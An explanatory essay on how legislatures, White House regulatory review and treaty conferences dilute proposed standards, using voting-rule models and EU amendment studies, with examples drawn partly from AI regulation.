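# How final decision-makers weaken proposed standards, and whether it happens with AI

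## Who proposes, who decides, and what counts as weakening

Many public standards are drafted by a regulator, a commission or a group of experts, but a different body (ministers, a parliament, a president's office, a conference of states) has to approve them before they bind anyone. The text usually changes before approval, and people who cared about the draft often complain that the final version is weaker. This complaint is common in fisheries and public health, and it now comes up regularly over rules for artificial intelligence. It is hard to check because "weaker" can mean several things and because some drafts deserve to be cut back.

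An invented clause shows the kind of change at issue. Suppose a commission proposes this:

> From 1 January 2028, developers of AI models shall have an independent laboratory test each model before release. The regulator may fine developers that fail to do so.

After a year of negotiation, the legislature adopts this:

> From 1 January 2030, developers of the largest AI models shall, where appropriate, test each model before release.

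The legislature also adds a sentence to the preamble encouraging developers to use independent laboratories. Someone skimming the adopted version would still see a testing requirement, but most developers now have no duty, the largest can run the tests themselves or conclude that testing is not appropriate, and the power to fine is gone.

### Two roles, three procedures

In this example, the commission is the proposer, the body that drafts a standard but cannot adopt it alone. The legislature is the final decision-maker, the body whose approval makes the text final. These terms describe only roles in a procedure, and the final decision-maker often knows much less about the subject than the proposer does.

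The European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposes most EU laws. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where national governments' ministers sit, must then agree on the same text. Each of these co-legislators settles its own position, and their negotiators meet the Commission's in closed sessions called trilogues. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, but Del Monte counts 973 of them between 2019 and 2024 in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from the Parliament's research service. Only 118 of that parliamentary term's 415 legislative files passed without one.

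The formal votes that follow a trilogue deal rarely change it, according to Leino-Sandberg's *Transparency and Trilogues*, which drew on 63 interviews with officials, politicians and their advisers. One ambassador could recall only one deal in three years that governments had reopened, on car emissions, after Germany's chancellor Angela Merkel intervened. So a handful of negotiators often makes the final decision on EU law, even though two large institutions formally hold that power.

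American agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), write the detailed rules that carry out acts of Congress. Under *Executive Order #12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993, significant rules go for review to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small unit in the president's budget office. These include rules that may affect the economy by $100 million or more in a year. OIRA circulates the draft to other departments and White House staff, normally for up to 90 days. According to *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, which Clark (2025) wrote as OIRA's acting head, the draft can be cleared without change, cleared with changes, returned to the agency for reconsideration, or withdrawn. Because the agency cannot publish a significant rule without clearance, the president's office is the decision-maker for most practical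 purposes, although the published rule carries the agency's name.

The order exempted independent commissions such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, until President Trump ended the exemption by executive order in 2025. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may dismiss the heads of such agencies at will, and the agencies must now coordinate their regulations with OIRA, according to The Straits Times' *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (2026).

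In treaty talks, proposers and deciders are harder to separate, because the states that negotiate a text also adopt it. The proposer is whoever is drafting the text at the time, which may be an expert group, a secretariat or the chair of the talks. Many conferences decide by consensus, which InforMEA, a United Nations information service on environmental treaties, defines as the absence of any formal objection. The presiding officer judges whether there has been such an objection, which leaves some room for interpretation. UN climate talks still have no formally agreed rules of procedure, and *Unanimity or standing aside* (2023) notes that consensus there has often meant unanimity among more than 190 parties.

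The Arms Trade Treaty shows that a few states can block a text under a consensus rule, unless its supporters can take it to a vote elsewhere. The United States, the largest arms exporter, had demanded that the treaty be negotiated by consensus. Reaching Critical Will (2009), a disarmament publication, recorded the worry that this would give every state a "veto". At the final conference in March 2013, Syria, Iran and North Korea objected, and the conference could not adopt the text. A few days later the treaty went to the UN General Assembly, which can decide by vote and adopted it by 154 to 3 with 23 abstentions (*What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?*). How much of a draft gets through depends heavily on the voting threshold and on the fallback that applies if talks fail.

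### Five dimensions of dilution

Dilution is a change between the proposal and the final text that makes a standard less demanding. Such changes can be sorted along five dimensions, and the invented clause illustrates all five.

| Dimension | What it concerns | Change in the invented clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Who or what the rule covers | All developers become developers of the largest models |
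| Strictness | How much the rule demands | A developer's own test replaces an independent laboratory's |
| Legal force | Whether compliance is obligatory | "Shall" becomes "shall, where appropriate" |
| Timing | When the duty begins | 2028 becomes 2030 |
| Enforcement | Who checks, and what follows a breach | The regulator loses the power to fine |

Changes to a proposed standard rarely all strengthen it or all weaken it. A legislature might double the fines but halve the number of companies subject to them. There is no common scale for comparing such changes, so calling a mixed text "weaker" overall is a judgement about which dimensions matter most.

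Short phrases that look trivial can let a regulated company dispute whether it has to meet an obligation. A member of the Council's legal service told Leino-Sandberg how negotiators put in "where appropriate" to win over one delegation and "if necessary" to win over another. Timing is also easy to misread, because a law can be in force before anyone has to comply with it. The European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* for legal drafters distinguishes the date a law enters into force from the date its provisions apply.

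### Relocation

Decision-makers can also weaken a requirement without changing its wording. They can do this through relocation, which means moving the requirement out of the binding text into a preamble, an annex, a voluntary code, a guideline or a later decision.

An EU law opens with a preamble of numbered paragraphs called recitals, which give the reasons for the law. The articles that follow create the duties. Under the EU's drafting guide, recitals may not contain normative provisions and must use non-mandatory language. The European Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* that a preamble "has no binding legal force" and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Courts do use recitals to interpret unclear articles. But if the laboratory test in the invented clause were moved word for word into a recital, a regulator could not fine anyone for skipping it.

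An annex, by contrast, is part of the law and as binding as the rest of it, but under the same guide it may not create a duty that the articles lack. The force of a requirement in an annex therefore depends on the article that refers to it. The wording "shall comply with Annex I" preserves nearly all of that force, while "shall take account of Annex I" preserves much less.

Scholars disagree about whether a copyright duty in the EU's AI Act applies to data mining outside the EU, because the sentence that says it does is in a recital, not an article. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots) to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including the opt-outs of rights holders who do not want their works mined for data. Recital 106 adds that this duty should hold wherever in the world the mining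 took place. Some scholars think the recital only spells out what already follows from putting a model on the EU market. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* argues instead that copyright is territorial, that the article does not itself extend the opt-out rules to copying abroad, and that a recital cannot do so. If that is right, a provider whose mining all happened outside the EU has no duty under EU copyright law to honour the opt-outs. The dispute shows that putting a sentence in a recital can limit its legal effect, but it is not evidence that anyone moved this one out of an article.

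Voluntary codes at first bind only the companies that sign them. Even so, according to the same Wolters Kluwer analysis, the worldwide copyright rule has more promise in the AI Act's code of practice, where signatories would accept it by choice, than in the recital. The Act also lets the Commission approve a code and give it general validity across the EU, so a requirement that ends up in a code may regain wider legal effect. A formal EU recommendation appears weaker, because the treaties give it "no binding force", as *EU Recommendations and Judicial Review* notes in discussing one on online gambling that Belgium challenged in court.

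### What becomes of outside input

Companies, campaigners, researchers and foreign governments press their views on both proposers and final decision-makers. The final decision-maker may adopt what they ask for, so that the binding text contains it in substance. It may instead relocate the request, so that it appears only in a recital, a code or a promise of later guidance, or drop it altogether.

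Adopting input can weaken a rule, because much of the input consists of requests for a lighter one. Leino-Sandberg cites research on REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, that examined 1,413 amendments members of the European Parliament had tabled to certain sections. The researchers could identify a source in the lobbying sector for 61 percent of them, but this figure doesn't show how much of the tabled text became law. Matching words are also imperfect evidence of influence, since several groups may ask for the same change and a drafter may have wanted it anyway.

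How well anyone can trace dropped input depends on what records are kept. American agencies must identify the substantive changes between the draft they sent for review and the rule they published, and must mark the ones that the budget office suggested, according to the EPA's summary of the order. Anyone can also ask for a 30-minute meeting with OIRA during a review, and OIRA publishes the attendees' names and the material they provide. But OIRA's *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings* says that, when responding to public comments, the agency need not consider views it receives only through such a meeting. Trilogues are less well documented. Leino-Sandberg found that they produce no joint minutes, so an outsider may know that a proposal was dropped but not who removed it.

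### Weaker than what?

Every claim of dilution compares the final text with an earlier baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the final text counts as weaker. In EU law, trilogue negotiators work from a "four-column document" that shows the possible baselines side by side, setting out the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's position, the Council's position and the emerging compromise.

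Whether the final decision-makers weakened a standard depends on which earlier version the final text is compared with. Suppose the Commission proposes a maximum fine of 2 percent of a company's turnover, the Parliament wants 6 percent, the Council wants 1 percent, and they settle on 3. Compared with the Commission's proposal, the maximum fine rose by half. A campaigner who had worked with the Parliament would report, just as accurately, that negotiators cut it in half. Researchers can measure how far a text has moved, but they have to choose the starting point themselves.

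OIRA's cost-benefit analysis uses a different baseline, the predicted state of the world without the rule. Against that baseline, even a badly weakened safety rule usually counts as an improvement. Under Clark's guidance, it is generally inappropriate to present a rule's effects without making the baseline clear, which is also good advice for arguments about whether a rule was weakened.

Bargaining also starts before the first draft appears, so comparing published texts will miss some of it. One member of the European Parliament told Leino-Sandberg that, while steering a law through, she spoke to the Commission official every day and to the Council's presidency many times a week. Clark encourages American agencies to contact OIRA staff before submitting a draft, even while they are still setting priorities. A proposer that expects opposition may soften a text in advance, which won't show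 up as a change. A proposer that expects to be bargained down may ask for more than it wants, which makes the later cuts look worse than they are.

### When the weaker text is the better one

The proposal may still be wrong. It may cost more than it achieves, be impossible to carry out, or cover matters outside the proposer's authority. How much risk is acceptable and who should pay to reduce it are only partly technical questions, and experts and officials may have no mandate to settle the rest. In the EU, the Commission proposes legislation, but the Parliament and the Council have the power to enact it. In the US, the corresponding argument is based on the president's authority. Clark's guidance quotes Trump's order on the need for officials with vast executive power to answer to an elected president. Clark also says that careful analysis sometimes shows that a rule should be stricter or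 looser than first seemed best.

Romer (2025) interviewed people on both sides of the American dispute for *Trump wants to change the way the White House handles government regulations*. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, expected review to push the independent agencies into more thorough analysis and better rules. Corey Frayer, who worked at the Securities and Exchange Commission under Joe Biden, called the change a terrible idea because markets trust a regulator that the White House cannot overrule. Dudley could be right about some rules and Frayer about others.

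The democratic argument establishes that the final decision-maker may change a draft. Whether a particular change was an improvement depends on why it was made, and the reasons are not always good. A parliamentary official told Leino-Sandberg that exhaustion is often the real motive for closing a file. A member who had helped negotiate a law on the energy efficiency of buildings admitted that they had known nothing about the subject and had relied on lobbyists to learn it. Some reasons are also better documented than others. When OIRA sends a rule back, it explains why in a letter, which it generally publishes. When a rule clears with changes, OIRA's public log records the outcome as "Concluded with Change", which could mean a corrected cost estimate or a discarded safety limit.

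## How voting rules and fallbacks decide how much of a proposal survives

Political scientists usually study the effects of voting rules and fallbacks with models that place every possible version of a standard on a line from lax to strict.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents an early and influential model of American referendums in which a body such as a school board proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets and the board cannot change. Romer and Rosenthal call the body that makes such a proposal the agenda setter. They assume that it wants as much spending as possible and knows exactly what voters will accept, so it proposes the largest budget that at least half of them will support over the fallback.

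### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to the strictness of a rule. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 100, the existing rule stands at 20, and a regulator wants 80. Five states must decide, and their ideal levels are 30, 45, 55, 70 and 75, so call them State 30, State 45 and so on. If talks fail, the existing rule stays, so the fallback is 20. Each state accepts any rule that is at least as close to its ideal as the fallback is.

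| State | Distance from ideal to fallback | Strictest text it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| State 30 | 30 − 20 = 10 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| State 45 | 45 − 20 = 25 | 45 + 25 = 70 |
| State 55 | 55 − 20 = 35 | 55 + 35 = 90 |
| State 70 | 70 − 20 = 50 | 70 + 50 = 120, so anything up to 100 |
| State 75 | 75 − 20 = 55 | 75 + 55 = 130, so anything up to 100 |

The regulator makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Under unanimity it needs State 30's vote, so the most it can get is 40. If four votes out of five are enough, it can ignore State 30 and go up to State 45's limit, which is 70. If three are enough, the limit is State 55's 90. The regulator wants only 80, so it proposes that. State 55 accepts because 80 is 25 points too strict for it, while the existing rule is 35 points too lax.

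Now suppose a simple majority may amend the draft freely. States 30, 45 and 55 all prefer 55 to 80, so they can replace the regulator's text with 55. No majority will then change it, because the same three states vote down anything stricter and States 55, 70 and 75 vote down anything laxer. The result is the ideal of the median state. The regulator needs three votes in either case, but losing control of the text lowers the standard by 25 points, from 80 to 55.

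### Changing the fallback

Suppose instead that an earlier law already set strictness at 60, and that this law stays in force if talks fail. The states' ideals are the same as before, but the texts they accept are different:

- State 30 is 30 points from the fallback and accepts anything from 0 to 60.
- State 45 is 15 points away and accepts 30 to 60.
- State 55 is 5 points away and accepts 50 to 60.
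- State 70 is 10 points away and accepts 60 to 80.
- State 75 is 15 points away and accepts 60 to 90.

The only number in all five ranges is 60, so the unanimity rule now produces 60 instead of 40. States 70 and 75 can veto any weakening, just as State 30 can veto any strengthening.

Oddly, a much laxer fallback has the same effect. If the fallback were 0, meaning no rule at all, State 30 would be 30 points away from it and would accept any rule up to 60, twice as strict as it prefers. Romer and Rosenthal make the general point that the worse the fallback is for the voters, the more the agenda setter can extract from them.

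| Votes needed | Fallback 0 | Fallback 20 | Fallback 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Four of five | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Three of five | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Three of five, free to amend | 55 | 55 | 55 |

A strict fallback helps the regulator under unanimity but hurts if the regulator needs only three or four votes. With the fallback at 60, only States 70 and 75 want anything stricter, and the regulator can no longer win State 55's vote by threatening a very lax rule. Romer and Rosenthal also showed that once the fallback is at or above the median, the agenda setter can do no better than keep it.

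Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model on school budgets in Oregon. School boards there needed voters' approval each year to spend more than a statutory amount, which depended on the district's spending in 1916 and was zero in many districts. The model predicts that districts with a zero amount will have larger budgets than otherwise similar ones, because their voters are choosing between the board's figure and no local school money. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted a plan then before Congress to review federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. Legislators unwilling to let a programme close might approve a bigger budget than before.

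### Veto players

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses the term "veto players" for the people and bodies whose agreement a country needs to change existing policy. In the United States they are the president and the two chambers of Congress, and in a coalition government they are usually the parties in the coalition. In general, policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and when they disagree more.

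The number of veto players can be misleading, though. Tsebelis (2000) showed in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that adding a veto player whose preferences lie between those of existing ones makes no difference. In the worked example, with unanimity and the fallback again at 20, a sixth state that wanted 50 would leave the result at 40. A sixth state that wanted 25 would be 5 points from the fallback, so it would accept nothing above 30, and the result would fall to 30. A hundred moderate governments could therefore adopt a stricter text than six governments, if one of the six is very reluctant.

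Tsebelis (2002) points out in *Veto Players* that it also matters less who writes the proposal when veto players leave little room for change. If State 30 made the take-it-or-leave-it offer instead of the regulator, it would propose 30, which every state prefers to 20. The regulator would lose 10 points under unanimity (30 instead of 40) but 50 under a three-of-five rule (30 instead of 80). A reviewer for the Independent Institute complained that the book does not acknowledge the obvious link to Romer and Rosenthal's fallback.

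In the European Union, the Single European Act of 1987 let ministers decide many matters by qualified majority (more than half the votes but less than all), where they had previously insisted on unanimity. According to Tsebelis, hundreds of laws followed and the single market was complete within five years. This is what the theory predicts, but many other things changed in those years, so it isn't a clean test of the voting rule.

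### The law of the least ambitious program

In a 1980 book on north-east Atlantic fisheries, the political scientist Arild Underdal gave the best-known statement of how unanimity weakens international agreements. He argued that when all significant parties must agree, and they consider a regulation only on its merits, they can adopt only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". This is the law of the least ambitious program. In the example, the law gives 40, the most that State 30 will accept. Japan used the consensus rule in roughly this way in the talks on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty.

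Underdal knew that arguments, payments and pressure sometimes change a reluctant state's position. In 1998 he also specified that only "pivotal" parties, those an agreement cannot do without, have a veto. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, accept the logic but think it applies to fewer cases than people often assume.

Some of their objections concern the voting rule. They cite a database of environmental regimes in which unanimity or consensus makes up 47 percent of the formal decision rules and 79 percent of those used in practice. This rather supports Underdal, since it suggests that states often seek consensus even where they could vote. But the exceptions can be large. Any state can join the 1946 whaling treaty, and a three-quarters majority can set quotas. *Intergovernmental Institutions*, by Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, recounts how the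 treaty's members banned commercial whaling in 1982 over the opposition of most whaling states.

The more serious objection to Underdal's law is that it assumes each state goes its own way without a deal, as happens with some fish stocks that several countries share. Often a common rule already exists and stays in force if talks fail, in which case unanimity also protects that rule from being weakened. At the EU's treaty conference of 1996–97, the United Kingdom led a group of governments that wanted to curb the European Court of Justice, but the plan needed unanimous support and failed. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, and could also veto lifting them once they were in place. Requiring unanimity can therefore hinder people who are trying to get a strong standard adopted, but help them keep it afterwards.

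Hovi and Sprinz also show that the order of voting can matter. Suppose the rule is unanimity, the fallback is 20, and the two proposed texts are 30 and 38. If 38 comes up first, State 30 vetoes it, knowing that everyone will then accept 30. If 30 comes up first, State 75 vetoes it, knowing that State 30 will then accept 38, because 38 is 8 points from State 30's ideal and the fallback is 10 points away. By setting the order, the chair in effect chooses which text passes.

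### Drafting with the outcome in mind

Anticipatory weakening happens when an agenda setter knows what others will accept and proposes only that, so it never loses a vote. Under unanimity with a fallback of 20, a well-informed regulator that wants 80 would propose 40 from the start. The states would adopt the proposal without visibly weakening it, even though the rule is half as strict as the regulator wanted.

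A simple majority's power to amend freely can also keep a regulator from publishing a draft at all. If the fallback is the existing standard of 60, a regulator that publishes a draft of 80 will end up with 55, so it does better to publish nothing and keep the 60.

There is some evidence that the European Commission behaves like this. Member states adopt about 19 in 20 of its proposals. That could be a sign of its power, but in *Anticipating Resistance*, Häge and Toshkov (2011) suspected that the Commission holds back proposals that governments would reject or turn against it. Unwritten proposals can't be counted, so they tested the idea indirectly, using directives (a type of EU law) proposed between 1976 and 2003. The Commission did propose more directives when the governments in the Council were more favourable to European integration. Häge and Toshkov only counted drafts, so they could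 not tell whether the Commission softened the ones it published.

The Commission can't always predict what will pass. Boranbay-Akan, König and Osnabrügge (2017) argue in *The imperfect agenda-setter* that its proposals are more likely to fail when it is unsure where the decisive votes lie. Rauh (2021) writes in *One agenda-setter or many?* that its departments differ considerably in how easily they can anticipate what will pass. Outsiders, meanwhile, usually have to guess at the Commission's motives. The Brussels think tank Bruegel wrote in its *First Glance* at the proposed EU budget for 2028–34 that the plan's limited ambition may reflect a fear that governments would reject a bolder one. But the Commission could also have wanted a modest budget.

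A regulator may instead ask for more than it expects to get. This would be foolish in a strict take-it-or-leave-it vote, because under unanimity a proposal of 100 fails and the rule stays at 20. It makes more sense where states can bargain the text down. Suppose the regulator wants 80, expects 40, publishes 100 and ends up with 40. The visible dilution is 60 points, but the regulator has lost 40 points compared with what it wanted and none compared with what it expected. If the same regulator had published 80 or 40 and the states had still adopted 40, the visible dilution would have been 40 points or zero. The size of the cut is therefore poor evidence of how much the final decision-makers weakened the standard, unless something else, such as internal drafts, shows what the proposer wanted.

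### Payments, pressure and smaller groups

The example treats each state's ideal as fixed and each text as a separate decision, but real negotiators can pay a state to accept a text it would otherwise reject. In 1911 Russia and the United States agreed to compensate Canada and Japan for giving up their fur seal harvests entirely, and Mitchell and colleagues credit the treaty's success to this arrangement. To move the five states from 40 to 55 under unanimity, someone would have to compensate State 30 with the equivalent of 15 points, because it would be 25 points from its ideal instead of the 10 it would face without a deal. States 55, 70 and 75 would each gain 15 points from the move, so they could afford to pay if a point is worth a similar amount of money to each state.

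Negotiators can also trade support across issues, so a state may accept a rule it dislikes in return for help on another issue. Tsebelis deliberately leaves such trades out of his theory because they could make almost any outcome acceptable, and the theory would then predict very little. The conference paper *Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?* adds that EU negotiators sometimes find new solutions during the talks, which a single scale from lax to strict cannot represent.

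States also differ in power. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took effect without the United States, so even a superpower's agreement is not always needed. If the others can do without State 30, they can go straight to 70. Reluctant governments may also give way when they are alone. In the 1980s, during talks on an EU directive about pollution from large power plants, other members compensated the United Kingdom's allies until it had none left. The United Kingdom could still have vetoed the directive, but it made concessions and agreed.

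Lobbying changes what states want, and the voting rule determines which state is worth lobbying. Under unanimity, an industry that talks State 30 down to 25 lowers the result from 40 to 30, but talking State 55 down to 45 has no effect. When only three of the five states must agree, talking State 55 down to 45 lowers the most it will accept from 90 to 70, so the regulator has to lower its proposal from 80 to 70. State 30's opinion doesn't affect the result under this rule.

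Finally, willing states can go further without the rest. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, argued that the way past Underdal's law is to have fewer countries in the key agreements and to choose the ones that matter most. In the example, all five states could adopt 40, and States 55, 70 and 75 could then negotiate a stricter protocol among themselves, with 40 as their fallback. State 55, which is 15 points from that fallback, would accept up to 70, and the other two would accept more, so the regulator could get 70 from these three even under unanimity. But the stricter protocol may achieve little if the activity it is meant to control takes place mostly in States 30 and 45, or can easily move there.

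## How much EU proposals change in Parliament and Council

Laws that pass more or less as drafted rarely make the news, so famous cases can't show whether final decision-makers usually weaken the proposals they receive. The European Union allows a broader test because the Commission publishes its proposals, the Parliament and the Council adopt most of them, and anyone can compare the proposals with the final laws. Political scientists have done this for more than a thousand laws and found that most of the final wording comes from the Commission, and that about one law in five passes with hardly any change. In environmental policy, the Parliament and the Council strengthened more proposals than they weakened, according to figures in *In the eye of the storm?* (Burns, 2019). But most of the other research counts changed words, which is a poor guide to strictness.

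### Counting edits

A minimum edit distance is the smallest number of editing steps that turns one text into another. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (Hermansson and Cross, 2016) applies the standard version, the Levenshtein distance, to laws word by word. It counts adding or deleting a word as one step and replacing a word as two.

The Levenshtein distance overstates how much a text has changed when passages are moved. If a drafter moves a 100-word paragraph much further down, the algorithm counts 100 deletions and 100 additions. Hermansson and Cross therefore wrote an alternative, DocuToads, which recognises moved passages of five words or more. It counts each move as one operation, and each replaced word as one operation too.

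A proposal might say that developers "shall" test each model before release and set out, in a separate 100-word paragraph, how they must report the results.

| Change | Levenshtein | DocuToads | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shall" becomes "may" | 2 | 1 | Removes the duty to test |
| "May" becomes "shall" | 2 | 1 | Creates a duty to test |
| The paragraph moves to a later article | 200 | 1 | Usually none |
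| The paragraph moves into the preamble | 200 | 1 | Removes the duty to report |

Neither measure distinguishes weakening a law from strengthening it, so both can produce the same score. DocuToads corrects the inflated score for reordered articles, but it gives the same low score when a paragraph loses its legal force by being moved into a recital. Hermansson and Cross argue that moving text doesn't generally imply a major policy change. That is reasonable for reordered articles, but not for paragraphs moved into recitals.

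They defend word counts more broadly by arguing that legislative language is very formal and hard to amend, so negotiators are unlikely to spend effort on words that don't matter. They tested the algorithms on 20 EU laws in which other researchers had identified 525 substantive amendments by hand. Across 60 pairs of versions, DocuToads accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the hand counts and the Levenshtein distance for 73 percent. So the software finds roughly as much change as a careful reader. But the readers also only counted amendments, so this test can't show whether a high score means a weaker law.

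### Do trilogues lead to larger changes?

Researchers have mostly used these methods to study trilogues. Negotiating privately in trilogues may make it easier for the Parliament and the Council to agree on changes to the Commission's text. *Legislative amendments and informal politics in the European Union* (Cross and Hermansson, 2017) used edit-distance algorithms to compare proposals with the resulting laws, and found more changes where the institutions had negotiated informally. A year later, the political scientist Amie Kreppel found no robust effect.

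Laloux's *The effect of trilogues on the European Commission's success in legislative negotiations* traced the larger changes to a classification problem. He examined 1,192 laws from 1999 to 2016 and scored each from 0 to 1, where the score is roughly the chance that a given word of the proposal changed during the negotiations. Informal deals produced 57 percent of these laws and the formal procedure about a quarter. The remaining 19 percent were "trivial agreements", which the Parliament and the Council adopted at first reading because they had nothing to negotiate.

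Earlier studies often put trivial agreements in the same group as formally negotiated laws, which made the formal procedure look gentler than it is. Laloux's estimates allow a rough reconstruction of the error:

- Trivial agreements changed 28 percentage points less than laws that the institutions negotiated formally and adopted at second reading.
- Trivial agreements make up about half of the mixed group (19 of 37 percentage points), so they pull its average down by about 14 points.
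- Laws from informal deals changed 4 points less than the formally negotiated laws.
- Against the mixed group, they therefore seem to change about 10 points more.

Laloux's own regression on the mixed data also adjusts for other features of the laws, and it estimates an effect of 12 points. This apparent effect disappeared once he separated out the trivial agreements. Informal and formal negotiation were practically indistinguishable when he used the number of changes instead of the score.

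This explains Cross and Hermansson's result better than Kreppel's, because according to Laloux, Kreppel had grouped the laws in much the same way. The two studies may also have differed in their samples or in what they adjusted for.

*Trilogues in EU Legislation* (Pierce, 2023) offers another explanation for the larger changes. The institutions tend to hold trilogues on complicated laws, which change more anyway. Cross and Hermansson had not adjusted for complexity. Pierce did, using DocuToads, and found no clear effect of trilogues in either direction, although he had expected them to reduce changes. He also used Wordfish, software that infers political positions from word frequencies, and concluded that trilogues limit ideological change. That finding deserves less weight because, in a test Hermansson and Cross describe, Wordfish correctly identified whether the Parliament or the Council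 had come closer to the final text for only nine of 20 laws.

The absence of a trilogue effect doesn't show how much power the Commission has. Laloux points out that the Commission may still be able to defend its proposals in closed meetings, or may never have been able to defend them anywhere. Its tools include threatening to withdraw a proposal and formally objecting to a Parliament amendment, which the Council can then accept only unanimously.

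Another method traces where the words of the final law came from. *Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?* describes software that checks whether each word first appeared in the Commission's proposal, in the Parliament's or the Council's position, or during the trilogues. *The Corridors of Power in Brussels* (Egendal, 2025) summarises the published results, in which 63 percent of the final wording came from the proposal, 33 percent from the two institutions' positions and 4 percent from the trilogues. The method covers only the final text, so it doesn't count wording that the negotiators deleted. Egendal warns that the 4 percent may include the most controversial parts.

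### The argument about secrecy

Even if trilogues don't increase the amount of change, their secrecy remains controversial. In the European Parliament's *Activity report 2009-2014*, officials conceded that questions about transparency were valid. In those years, 85 percent of the laws that the Parliament and the Council adopted jointly were agreed at first reading. In the 2019–2024 term, according to Egendal, every agreement came at first reading or early in the second.

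*Investigation of informal trilogue negotiations since the Lisbon Treaty* (Kluger Dionigi and Koop, 2017) found that the Parliament had become more open than the Council. The Parliament's negotiating team included all the political groups, worked from a mandate that the full Parliament had endorsed, and reported back to a committee whose meetings anyone could watch online. The Council had customs but no written rules for trilogues, and it published its mandate only when ministers had formally approved one. When they hadn't, outsiders had no baseline for judging what governments had conceded.

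Kluger Dionigi and Koop also report a complaint about the quality of legislation. The Commission assesses the likely effects of its own proposals, but the Parliament and the Council make limited use of such assessments for major amendments. A late change may therefore weaken a law, or make it needlessly expensive, without anyone estimating its effects. They note that the complaint applies to any heavily amended law, whether or not it went through a trilogue.

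Trilogues are only partly secret. Research that Egendal reviews describes them as not transparent but permeable, because civil society groups have extensive ties to the negotiators. People with good contacts can often learn what is happening. Other research in his review found that business groups had adapted better to the closed setting than other interests had.

### The Council usually has the edge

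Some researchers ask experts to place each institution's position on a numerical scale, because word counts can't show who won an argument. Suppose the Council wants a strictness of 40 on one disputed issue, the Commission 80 and the Parliament 90, and the final law comes out at 50. Weights of 80 percent for the Council, 20 percent for the Parliament and zero for the Commission would predict this exactly. Other weights would also fit this one case, so researchers look for the combination that best predicts outcomes across many issues.

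In *The distribution of power among EU institutions* (2013), Costello and Thomson used data on the institutions' preferences, covering proposals negotiated between 1999 and 2009. According to Egendal, their predictions had the fewest errors when they gave the Commission no influence, and they were among the researchers who found the Council stronger than the Parliament. These results can be consistent with the finding that 63 percent of the final wording comes from the Commission, because most of the wording in a law may be uncontroversial and the Commission can still lose on the disputed points.

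*Bicameral politics in the European Union* attributes part of the Council's advantage to a voting rule. The Parliament can amend a proposal at first reading with a majority of the votes cast, but to amend the Council's text at second reading it needs a majority of all its members. In the 705-seat Parliament that Pierce describes, this meant 353 votes. If only 600 members voted, 301 could amend at first reading but not at second, so absent members in effect helped the Council.

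A strong Council weakens a proposal only when governments want something laxer than the Commission does. This has often been the case with environmental law, which is why campaigners have long looked to the Parliament for help.

### Environmental law

Burns examined 75 environmental laws that the Commission proposed and the EU adopted between September 2004 and December 2016. She scored each proposal and each final text from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the text weakened existing law, 2 meant it was neutral, and higher scores meant it was more ambitious. Most laws kept the same score as the proposal. Only five ended with a lower score, while her figures for each parliamentary term include at least ten that ended with a higher one.

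She found clear evidence that the Parliament had pushed for the weaker text in only one of the five. In 2011 the Commission proposed adding three pharmaceutical substances, two of them hormones in contraceptives, to a list of water pollutants with binding limits. The Parliament moved all three to a watch list, so governments would monitor them but not have to reduce them. Its committee said the evidence was not strong enough, but the EU's scientific advisers had supported the limits for both hormones and expressed doubts only about the third substance, the painkiller diclofenac. The other argument was cost, and one British member cited an estimate of €35 billion over 20 years for treating wastewater in the UK alone.

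The Parliament had less success when it tried to tighten national limits on air pollution. It wanted binding limits for 2025, five years before the Commission's 2030 targets. Farming groups and several governments, especially those of the UK and Poland, lobbied against the plan. The final law left out methane and exempted governments from complying after exceptionally hot or cold years.

On plastic bags, by contrast, the Commission proposed reducing consumption without setting targets. It pointed out that the average person used four bags a year in Denmark and 466 in Poland, Portugal and Slovakia. The Parliament added targets, the Council agreed, and the law passed even though the Commission had considered withdrawing the proposal. Manufacturers outside the EU made most of the bags, so there was little industry lobbying. Burns concludes that the Parliament's influence depended mainly on who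 would bear the costs, whether powerful industries mobilised, and what the Council wanted.

Each of her scores covers a whole law, so opposite changes can cancel out. In a law on batteries, the Parliament gave cadmium batteries another year on the market but also brought mercury batteries under the rules, and the score stayed the same.

A more important limitation is that some of the weakening happened before the Commission published its proposals. About 6.5 percent of its environmental proposals from 2004 to 2009 would have weakened existing law, compared with 19 percent from 2009 to 2014, after the financial crisis.

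Burns and colleagues had earlier studied the amendments the Parliament adopted to environmental laws between 1999 and 2009. Few weakened the proposal, and the exceptions mostly dealt with new member states, the military or unusual geography. But the Parliament had become less ambitious as it gained power. It had little to lose by asking for a great deal when it expected to be defeated, but once it had a real chance of winning, it asked for what the Council might accept.

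### Whose input survives

*Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015) examined 70 Commission proposals from 2008 to 2010 and found that business was less successful than citizens' groups at getting what it wanted. Business often defended the existing rules, while the Commission and the Parliament wanted to change them.

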